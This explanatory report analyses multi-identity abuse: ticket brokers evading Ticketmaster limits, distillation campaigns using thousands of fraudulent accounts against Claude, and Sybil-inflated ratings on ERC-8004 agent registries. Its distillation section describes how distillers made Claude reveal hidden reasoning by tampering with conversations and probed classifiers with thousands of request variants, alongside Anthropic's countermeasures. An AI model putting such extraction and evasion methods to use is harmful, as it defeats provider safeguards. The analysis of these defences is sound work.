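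Artists have limited scope to switch to a stricter seller, because Ticketmaster handles about 80% or more of first-time ticket sales for concerts at major venues, according to the FTC. In April 2026 a jury in a separate case found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised this market, according to Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026). Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

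### Live Nation's answer

Live Nation denies wrongdoing. In its October 2026 answer, described in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026), the company argues that Congress wrote the act to protect ticket sellers from brokers. In earlier cases, the FTC treated Ticketmaster as the company whose controls the brokers had bypassed. Ticketmaster says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting ticket scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025.

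Those figures show considerable effort against automated buying, but they don't disprove the main allegation. A broker who pays people to buy through many accounts may never appear in a count of bots. Elite Events allegedly employed hundreds of people to buy tickets. A seller could sincerely try to keep bots off its site because they slow down sales for everyone, while tolerating brokers who buy by other means.

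Live Nation also argues that the suit would backfire. The act applies only when someone gets around a control, so a seller with no limits and no checks can't break it. If sellers become liable whenever a broker gets past their controls, they may drop their limits or close their resale marketplaces, and fans would have to buy from less reliable sites.

This argument has some force, because the law places the risk on sellers that promise a limit. But the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster knew which brokers were breaking the limits and kept selling their tickets, not that every missed broker makes the company liable. A seller could keep its limits and reduce its risk by refusing to resell tickets from accounts it has already connected to one buyer. The "should have known" standard is more difficult, because better detection might give a seller more knowledge to act on and more liability if it doesn't.

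Live Nation said that the ruling against Key Investment Group supported its own request to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. A judge in Los Angeles denied that request on September 28, 2026. Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the company must now hand over internal records, and quotes Live Nation's statement that the suit is "misguided and will ultimately fail". On November 19, the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike ten of the company's twelve remaining defences. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation wants it to start that October.

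The FTC has continued to sue brokers. *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency accused the company of bypassing security measures to buy millions of tickets. A broker called Reps & Company was on Ticketmaster's 2018 slide, with 1,074 accounts and 102,968 concert tickets, more than any of the other four brokers.

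## Fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The companies allegedly wanted to collect enough of Claude's answers to train competing models.

### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. A developer sends the stronger model a large set of tasks, saves the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic prohibits others from distilling Claude without permission.

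The weaker model learns very little from a single exchange (one request and the stronger model's answer). An answer that fixes an error in a shop's payment software doesn't show how to design a database or read a chart. The developer needs examples of every kind of task the weaker model should handle, and enough of each for it to learn a general approach. The developer may also have the stronger model write tens of thousands of practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts at them.

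The number of exchanges varies widely between campaigns. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, while the largest campaign against Claude involved more than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation brought significant gains in the company's own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A distiller may therefore still get enough exchanges even if the number is cut sharply.

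### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total.

The companies reached Claude through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and sell access to people who can't buy it directly. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

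In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of running a later, larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Euronext, 2026). The campaign mainly targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

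The accounts in the February case averaged about 670 exchanges each. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 each over 45 days, or about 26 a day. A programmer who works with Claude all day could send more than 26 a day, so a limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop many honest customers.

But the number of exchanges per account varied widely between campaigns. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average. Later campaigns varied even more. The table uses Anthropic's figures, most of which are approximate.

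| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million a day | 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

The figure of 26 a day also assumes that every account lasted the full 45 days. If a typical account lasted five days before a ban, it would have handled about 230 exchanges a day. Zhipu's accounts may also have been busier than the table shows, because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in the same ten days to the company.

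Moonshot's average was low for a different reason. Anthropic found that the company was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, showing them Claude's answers and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model.

Alibaba's campaign seems to have grown after Anthropic wrote to the senators. The September figure of 151 million exchanges covers May to July. The June letter's count included at most 28.8 million of these, which leaves at least 122 million. If all of those took place after June 5, the daily rate more than tripled, from 640,000 to 2.2 million. But Anthropic may instead have found earlier exchanges it had missed.

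### Two rules to get around

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Their limit is effectively zero, so splitting their activity can't bring them under it. To get access, they have to pose as someone else, and in principle one false account is enough.

Anthropic also limits how much each account can use its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to Claude. The more requests a company wants to send beyond this limit, the more accounts it needs. If Anthropic opened access to China, companies there would no longer need to fake their nationality, but a company that wanted millions of exchanges would still have reason to split them across accounts.

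The usage limits probably don't explain most of the 25,000 accounts, since 26 exchanges a day per account is so few. Anthropic thought DeepSeek had spread its requests over several accounts to increase the volume, to keep working if one account failed, and to avoid detection. A company that expects bans needs spare accounts, and keeping each account's activity ordinary helps it avoid detection. The limits matter more at peak times, when each account has to send hundreds of requests a day.

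Some distillers don't need accounts of their own. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Adding up the activity on SenseTime's own accounts would not have revealed these purchases. The users who sent the requests could each have been well within their limits and unaware that an intermediary was saving and selling the answers.

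### How the accounts gave themselves away

Anthropic's example of a distillation request asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is not suspicious, and an account that sent 100 slightly different versions of it would not be unusual. But 300 such accounts would together send 30,000 near-identical requests for the same skill.

DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. This combination is much harder to explain among supposedly unrelated customers than any one of the signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation. Colleagues, for example, may share a company card and work the same hours.

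Anthropic used technical details attached to the requests to identify who was behind the accounts, because links between accounts do not show this. It says these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to individual DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

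Splitting the work across more accounts makes each one less noticeable, but it also creates a larger group of accounts with something in common. Iannucci and colleagues calculated that larger coordinated groups are easier to detect. A careful distiller can vary the payments and the timing, but has less freedom to vary the requests because they have to cover whatever the new model is supposed to learn.

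Forwarding real customers' requests largely avoids that constraint, because different customers send different requests. A search for repeated prompts would probably find little in Moonshot's forwarded traffic, so the provider has to rely more on payments, network addresses and other signs of a reseller.

### The September advisory

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which makes three recommendations to AI companies. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

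1. **Detect unusual activity.** Companies should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. They should also watch how heavily customers use each subscription, and look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.
2. **Alter the answers.** If a company suspects distillation, it should subtly change its model's responses so that they are less useful for training.
3. **Share information.** AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers should compare what they see in order to find campaigns spread across several of them.

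In the cost condition, detection raises p, the chance of being caught. The advice about subscriptions reflects that some distillers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscriber pays a fixed price for an allowance, so each exchange costs less as the team uses more of it. But an honest customer with an urgent deadline may also use up a new subscription's allowance right away.

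Altered answers lower v, the value of each exchange. They could be quite effective because a distiller may not notice the damage until after training. But an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing it, and could act on a wrong one. If that customer got an error message instead, they would know there was a problem and could complain. The agencies note that distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

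Sharing information raises p where each company sees only part of a campaign. A card linked to 40 accounts at each of five providers is linked to 200 in total. Sharing also makes it harder for distillers to move to another provider after a ban, which some of them use software to do automatically. The banks' experience is not very encouraging, since few of their suspicious activity reports mention shared information. AI companies at least have a commercial reason to cooperate, because the same distillers are copying all of them.

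### Protecting Claude's written reasoning

In October 2026 Anthropic announced newer defences, several of which protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. This reasoning is particularly useful for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement, reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing errors in real software. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

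Claude's API does not show customers Claude's full reasoning. It returns an encrypted copy, which the customer's program sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found ways to make Claude reveal the reasoning by tampering with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the earlier conversation has been changed. If it has, the API rejects the request or, if the developer chooses, answers without the old reasoning.

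On some models Anthropic has also tied the reasoning to the account that produced it. Another account can send the encrypted copy, but Claude will not read it unless the two accounts are linked, for instance because they belong to the same parent organisation. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't keep using the encrypted reasoning it collected there through a new, unlinked account.

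Both measures lower v. The second makes what one account obtains worth less to the others, much like a ticket that admits only its original buyer. Anthropic doesn't need to find out who controls the accounts for either measure, but it still has to define an account. The technical version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* defines it as the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a project on Google's version of the service.

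Anthropic introduced the check on earlier conversation gradually. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. Abuse was most concentrated among new accounts, and starting with them spared established customers a sudden change. But it left older accounts unchecked on those models, which made them more valuable to distillers. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, the check applies to every account.

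The burden falls on honest developers whose programs edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or change which tools Claude can use. Their requests may now fail until they rewrite those programs. In the meantime, they can let the API discard the affected reasoning, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which they pay for. Anthropic has added other ways to make the most common edits.

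### Blocking requests and charging for them

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning. Splitting requests across accounts does not help much, because a classifier can classify a request by its content and will usually block the same technique on one account as on another. Blocking lowers v, because a blocked exchange is worth nothing to the distiller.

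The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to 许. Because most requests are honest, even this low rate can make mistakes a large share of what it blocks. Suppose a million requests include 10,000 attempts at extraction, and the classifier catches 90% of them. It blocks 9,000 attempts and up to 990 honest requests, so up to about one blocked request in ten is a mistake. If distillers give up and only 1,000 attempts remain, the same classifier catches 900 of them and still blocks up to 999 honest requests, so more than half of the blocked requests could be mistakes.

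These mistakes became more expensive for customers on September 24, when Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests that it blocks before Claude produces any output, including attempts to extract reasoning (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). It charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives.

Charging for blocked requests also lowers v, and the distiller pays the same total no matter how many accounts it uses. Suppose each attempt is priced at one cent and one in 50 succeeds. Each success costs one cent if blocked attempts are free, but 50 cents if they are charged. Charging for blocked attempts makes an accurate classifier a stronger deterrent.

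A charge per request does much less to stop a distiller from searching for a new technique. One company tried more than 12,000 variations of a request, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones at a larger scale. At one cent each, those attempts would have cost about $120. Many fraudulent accounts also use stolen cards or login details, so someone else may pay.

Accounts that keep trying also get lower usage limits, which reduces the cap, c, only for the accounts under suspicion. A distiller can move its requests to spare accounts, but it then needs more accounts for the same number of exchanges.

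### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. A ban is a small penalty when the account is cheap to replace. An account running at Alibaba's peak rate of 860 exchanges a day would handle about 70 in two hours. If a replacement costs a dollar, the ban adds about 1.4 cents to each exchange, while a 2,000-token answer from Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4 cents at the list price. Quick bans make distillation more expensive, but not prohibitively so for a large company.

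Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and act against all of them. This aggregation rule works only on the accounts Anthropic has found. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One reseller may therefore control accounts used by several AI companies, and one AI company may use several resellers.

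Since October 20, businesses that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can ban one customer instead of the whole business. This gives honest resellers a good reason to provide the information, but fraudulent ones could leave it out or invent customers. The measure therefore mainly protects people who share an honest reseller with a distiller.

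Anthropic also requires some users to prove their identity if it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve. Those who fail lose their accounts. This raises k, the cost of an identity, mostly for users who look suspicious. In February, Anthropic had already tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

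The law adds little to these penalties. US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). The White House said in April that it would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Lawfare's writers doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI companies.

### A fall of 90 to 99 percent

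Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

This is a much better result than bans alone seem to have achieved, but a 90% reduction would still leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February case collected in total. A 99% reduction would leave about 1.5 million. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens rather than exchanges.

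Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true fall is smaller if distillers have found methods it doesn't know about. Distillers can also still train on ordinary answers and summaries, and some may have moved elsewhere. Before these measures, Zhipu had given up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences.

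The defences also cost Anthropic sales. It says it has turned away "meaningful revenue" from distillers, amounting to trillions of tokens. At the list prices for Opus 5.5, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if they were all input and $20 million if they were all output. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier, since distillers are paying customers. Ticketmaster has a similar incentive to tolerate brokers, but Anthropic has more to lose by tolerating distillers, because they use its product to build competing ones.

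### How much distillation explains

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. In April, the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of large-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice.

The evidence of extensive copying is fairly strong. It comes mainly from Anthropic's records, which outsiders can't inspect. But OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation attacks, and the US agencies named five of the seven companies that Anthropic had accused by September. How much the copying contributed to Chinese models is less clear. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical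 core" of the six companies' work.

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of data a company collects doesn't determine how much its model improves. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both came out later that year, months after the original R1, so either the dates are wrong or the list refers to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

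Anthropic's experiment shows that full reasoning is more useful than summaries, but the published scores don't show how well the same model would have done without distillation. To measure how much Claude's answers contributed to a Chinese model, someone would have to train it with and without them, which only its developer could easily do.

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies' progress does not show that US export controls on advanced chips have failed, because much of that progress came from copying, and copying on this scale also requires chips. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have published its February findings to build a case against selling Chinese companies more chips, according to TechInformed. That motive would explain the timing but would not make the findings false. An analyst named Qian told ASIS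 International that such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

The October defences may provide some evidence of how much Chinese models depend on Claude's reasoning. If they depend on it heavily, they should improve more slowly now that distillers get much less of it. If they keep improving at the same rate, that could mean distillation was never very important, or that the companies are now copying someone else's model.

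## Open markets where AI agents can register many times

Anthropic can close any account it distrusts, but some newer markets for AI agents have no one with that power. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls these markets open environments, where agents deal with one another over public infrastructure without a central governing authority.

Where agents are easy to register, their number can greatly overstate the number of people behind them. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Owning many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but anyone who treated those agents' votes as separate opinions would have counted the same people many times. In a market where agents choose sellers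 by their ratings, that mistake can cost money.

### How agents register and rate one another

Suppose a company's AI agent wants to buy a market report from another agent it has never dealt with. It can pay without anyone at the company reviewing the purchase, so it needs some way to judge the seller. ERC-8004 is a technical standard for public registries meant to help with this. It began as a draft, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's *ERC-8004* (2025), and has been live on Ethereum since January 29, 2026. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep together so that no single company controls it.

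One registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what it offers, and another stores ratings. Anyone can register as many agents as they like, including several copies of the same agent, for a transaction fee, and nobody checks who they are. A reviewer needs only an address, the blockchain's equivalent of an account, which takes seconds to create.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's owner or approved operator can't rate it from their own address. Their limit is zero ratings, so one extra address is enough to get around it. One draft warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. That draft required an agent to authorise each reviewer, but it could still have authorised its owner's other addresses. The version now in use drops this requirement.

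The registry calculates an average only for reviewers the buyer lists. This is supposed to protect buyers, but they have little to help them decide whom to list. Reviewers also lose privacy, because they have to keep an address that others recognise. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that anyone can then link all of a reviewer's dealings with an agent.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three busiest blockchains using the standard had 173,473 registered agents by May 13, 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the total across blockchain markets was more than 550,000 by October. Few of these registrations seem to be working agents. In May, 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one declared service. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur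 and Khusumanegara, 2026) likewise describes early adoption on Ethereum as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

Ownership is also concentrated. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted the agents in Ethereum's registry up to June 9 and found that about 40% belonged to owners with more than 250 agents each, and that about 95% had never received a rating. But agents held by one address aren't always controlled by one party. An address associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, probably because it was registering agents for the platform's users.

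### Reviewers funded from the same source

A new blockchain address has no money, so someone has to send it coins before it can pay the transaction fee for submitting a rating. The blockchain records the sender, and Xiong and colleagues used this record to look for reviewers who might share a controller.

For each reviewer, they found the address that had first sent it money, then the address that had first funded that one, and so on back to the start. If address A first funded B and C, and B first funded D, then B, C and D belong to one group. They also joined groups across the three blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They left out funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same one.

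| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, the about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all of the ratings. A buyer who ignored their ratings would have had none left for more than three-quarters of the rated agents.

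Shared funding suggests coordination because someone who sets up fifty addresses will often fund them all from one source. But strangers may also share a funder. Customers who withdraw coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange can all receive them from one address, and exchanges often use ordinary addresses for this, so excluding smart contracts would not remove them. A platform may also give new users their first coins to try the service. Such coincidences become more likely when funds are traced back several steps. The method can also miss a careful splitter who funds each address from a different source.

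Behaviour gives stronger evidence in some cases. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each gave exactly ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way. The main test excluded the funder because it was a smart contract, and the researchers found the operator only by tracing who had called the contract. The flagged share is therefore not an upper limit on coordination, and it is not a lower limit either.

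Coordinated ratings aren't necessarily dishonest. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder was behind 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70, which is an odd score for someone promoting their own agents. Among agents there with both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the average by a median of 9 points, while on Ethereum they raised it by a median of 11. A company that tests agents automatically from several addresses could produce a pattern like the one on BNB Smart Chain, and its scores might be useful, but they would all represent one opinion.

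Regardless of who funded whom, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent any agent the kind of payment that agents there normally accept.

### The price of a better score

A dishonest seller needs few ratings to improve its score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is M, the number of top ratings needed to reach a threshold τ is

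k = n(τ − m)/(M − τ), rounded up

For example, an agent with three ratings averaging 80 needs three more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, since (240 + 300)/6 = 90. With sixty ratings averaging 80, it would need sixty more. But rated agents have on average two to seven ratings, depending on the blockchain, and the median agent needs one more to reach 90, so the median cost is the fee for a single rating, between $0.0027 and $0.055.

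The formula makes ratings look harder to manipulate than they are, because it assumes that no rating can exceed 100. The registry accepts almost any number, since developers also use it to record revenue and response times. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a rival could bring that average down to zero with one rating of about −155,000. A buyer can discard such values or use the median instead of the average. It can also count each reviewer only once, which would limit the influence of the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times. But a controller with enough addresses can get past this per-entity cap for a few cents.

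Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of changing an agent's score with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, 259 times that cost. This shows how cheap the ratings are, but it doesn't measure the profit from cheating, because an agent's past income isn't the extra income a better score would bring. They did not test whether buyers had lost money by relying on false ratings. In the cost condition, k is a fraction of a cent and p·F is close to zero, so even a very small gain would make an extra identity worthwhile.

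The researchers recommend capping the influence of each group of reviewers with the same funder. This aggregation rule would work against anyone who funds many addresses from one place. But once the rule was known, splitters would have good reason to use several funders. Honest reviewers who funded their addresses through the same exchange would also have to share one cap.

### Which reputation systems resist extra identities

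Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation system can resist extra identities, so the problem is not limited to the way ERC-8004 calculates an average. A system is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom. This means that two participants who traded all their ratings, given and received, would also trade scores.

For example, if five honest agents have rated one another and Ana has the highest score, an attacker can register five fakes and have them rate each other in the same pattern. A scoring rule based only on the pattern of ratings must give Ana and her copy the same score, so the attacker now controls an agent tied for the best score in the market. Giving every agent an equal score would avoid this, but the scores would then be useless for choosing between agents.

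The alternative is an asymmetric system, in which an agent's score depends on who requests it. Suppose a buyer counts only agents it can reach through a chain of trust starting from itself. The copied group then gets nothing, because the attacker can copy everything except the buyer's own decisions about whom to trust, and so no chain leads to the copies.

Asymmetry alone isn't enough to resist extra identities. Suppose the buyer trusts Ben, Ben trusts a dishonest agent, and that agent vouches for 100 fakes, all of which recommend the same seller. If the buyer counts recommendations from everyone it can reach, the seller gets 100 of them because Ben made one mistake. Cheng and Friedman therefore set out conditions under which systems based on paths or flows resist extra identities. In a flow-based system, each link can carry only a limited amount of trust, so the 100 fakes together can't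 receive more than Ben's link to the dishonest agent can carry.

### Trust as a limited capacity

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses this idea to decide which payments an agent may make. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is the most money the first agent will risk on the second. A buyer can pay a seller only if paths of links from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity for the whole amount.

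Suppose Ana's agent trusts Ben's for $10, and Ben's trusts Carl's for $8. Ana's agent wants to buy a $5 report from Carl's. A search program finds the path through Ben's agent, and a smart contract checks it, sends Carl the $5 and reserves $5 on each link. Until Ana's agent gives feedback, the first link has only $5 free and the second has only $3.

If the feedback is positive, the two links return to $10 and $8, and the contract adds a new $5 link directly from Ana to Carl. Neutral feedback, or no feedback by a deadline, restores the two links but adds nothing. Negative feedback permanently reduces them to $5 and $3. Ana's agent doesn't get its money back, but less can be lost through that path next time.

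Suppose honest agents have two links to a dishonest group, each with a capacity of $10. Two honest agents each pay $10 into the group, one over each link, so both links are full. The group then registers a thousand more agents and gives them links worth $1,000 to one another. A third honest agent still can't pay any of them, because every path from an honest agent into the group uses one of the full links. The honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk.

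In general, if H is the set of honest agents and A the set of dishonest ones, then at any moment

total at risk from H to A ≤ sum of the capacities of all links from H to A

Because of the reservations, two payments can't use the same $10 of trust, so the bound holds even when many agents pay at once. Nobody has to know which agents are dishonest or who controls them, because the bound holds for every way of dividing the agents into two groups, including the division between honest and dishonest agents. This is a big advantage over an aggregation rule, which can only add up activity across identities that someone has already connected.

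### The test with 10,000 false identities

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a network from payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum from January to August 2026. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They picked five separate regions of the network, treated each in turn as dishonest, and added between one and 10,000 false identities to it. They then compared AgentValve with two simpler rules. One allows larger payments to a group with more positive ratings, and the other uses the reported value of the group's past sales.

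All three rules were set to allow the same amount, C, with one false identity. With m false identities, each of the simpler rules allowed m × C, while AgentValve still allowed C. If C were $20, 10,000 false identities would put $200,000 at risk under a simple count and $20 under AgentValve.

A working program had to produce this result, because the simpler rules have no upper limit and the proof already guarantees AgentValve's limit. The result is good evidence that the prototype works as its designers intended, but it doesn't show how real attackers would respond. The network also started from the optimistic assumption that every past payment had left the buyer satisfied.

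A payment over a direct link from buyer to seller costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, a little over three times as much as an ordinary transfer. Positive feedback adds roughly $0.01 to $0.07. With a path of eight links, the payment itself costs $0.11 to $0.56. These fees are negligible for a $500 purchase but prohibitive for many of the tiny payments that agents now make. They would probably be much lower on Base, where a rating costs about a twentieth as much.

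### Where the first trust comes from

A new network has no links, so AgentValve needs some agents that everyone accepts as honest. Whoever sets up the system chooses these agents, called TrustRoots, and gives them the first links. Some arrangement of this kind is hard to avoid, because Douceur showed that a large system without a central authority can't realistically rule out Sybil attacks. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also describes inherent trade-offs between making a reputation system general, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil attacks.

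The roots matter most to newcomers. A new buyer has no links, so it makes its first payment through a root, without needing a link to that root. If the root is honest, the root's link to the seller limits the loss. A dishonest root could create unlimited capacity to its own fake sellers and send new buyers to them, and the bound would not protect those buyers. AgentValve is open to anyone, but newcomers are safe only if someone has chosen the roots well.

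A new seller can get a link from a root by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity. Splitting doesn't reduce the price, because 100 fake sellers that pay $5 each get $500 of capacity in total, the same as one seller that pays $500. A seller that pays $5, cheats one buyer out of $5 and gets negative feedback gains nothing.

The fee works less well if buyers are slow to notice fraud. Suppose the seller's reports look convincing and buyers discover the errors only after the feedback deadline. The contract then treats each sale as neutral and restores the $5 link, so the seller can use it again. After twenty sales the seller has taken $100 for a $5 fee, although no more than $5 was ever at risk at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the amount at risk at a given time, not the total lost over time. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to complain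 but would also tie up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

Much of the burden of this protection falls on honest newcomers. A newcomer that pays $5 can have only $5 of unresolved sales at a time through the root, however good its work is. A seller of $500 reports has to pay $500 before its first sale or start by selling something much cheaper. Each satisfied buyer adds a link, so the allowance can grow fairly quickly, but the first sales are the hardest to get. Each root also has a limited budget for new links, and newcomers may have to wait when it runs out.

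*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents vote on what to add to a shared knowledge base, and every agent gets at least a small fixed voting weight for free. Someone with thousands of identities could accumulate a lot of voting weight this way, so the system also makes newcomers build a record on low-stakes topics before they may review. AgentValve's fee is harsher on someone with little money, but it doesn't depend on recognising which newcomers are real.

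The network also has to be dense enough for buyers to reach sellers. In the network built from Ethereum payments, only 1.8% of possible pairs had any path between them. Even between connected pairs, the most permissive settings allowed only half of the test payments, which were about $12 or less. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, all payments went through. AgentValve would therefore suit a busy market much better than today's, where it would block much honest trade.

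### Careless trust and false complaints

The bound depends only on how much honest agents trust dishonest ones. If a thousand honest agents each have a $10 link to a dishonest group, they can lose $10,000 to it in total, and AgentValve will allow every payment. Adding fake agents to the group doesn't raise the bound, but persuading another thousand honest agents to open $10 links would double it.

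Gaining trust dishonestly may not be very difficult, because positive feedback creates trust links automatically. A dishonest seller can provide $1,000 worth of good reports, collect $1,000 of trust along with the payments, and then start sending worthless ones. If its reports are cheap to produce, it earns money while it builds trust. An AI agent that buys without human review may also give positive feedback to anything that looks plausible, and a seller could design its reports to look plausible.

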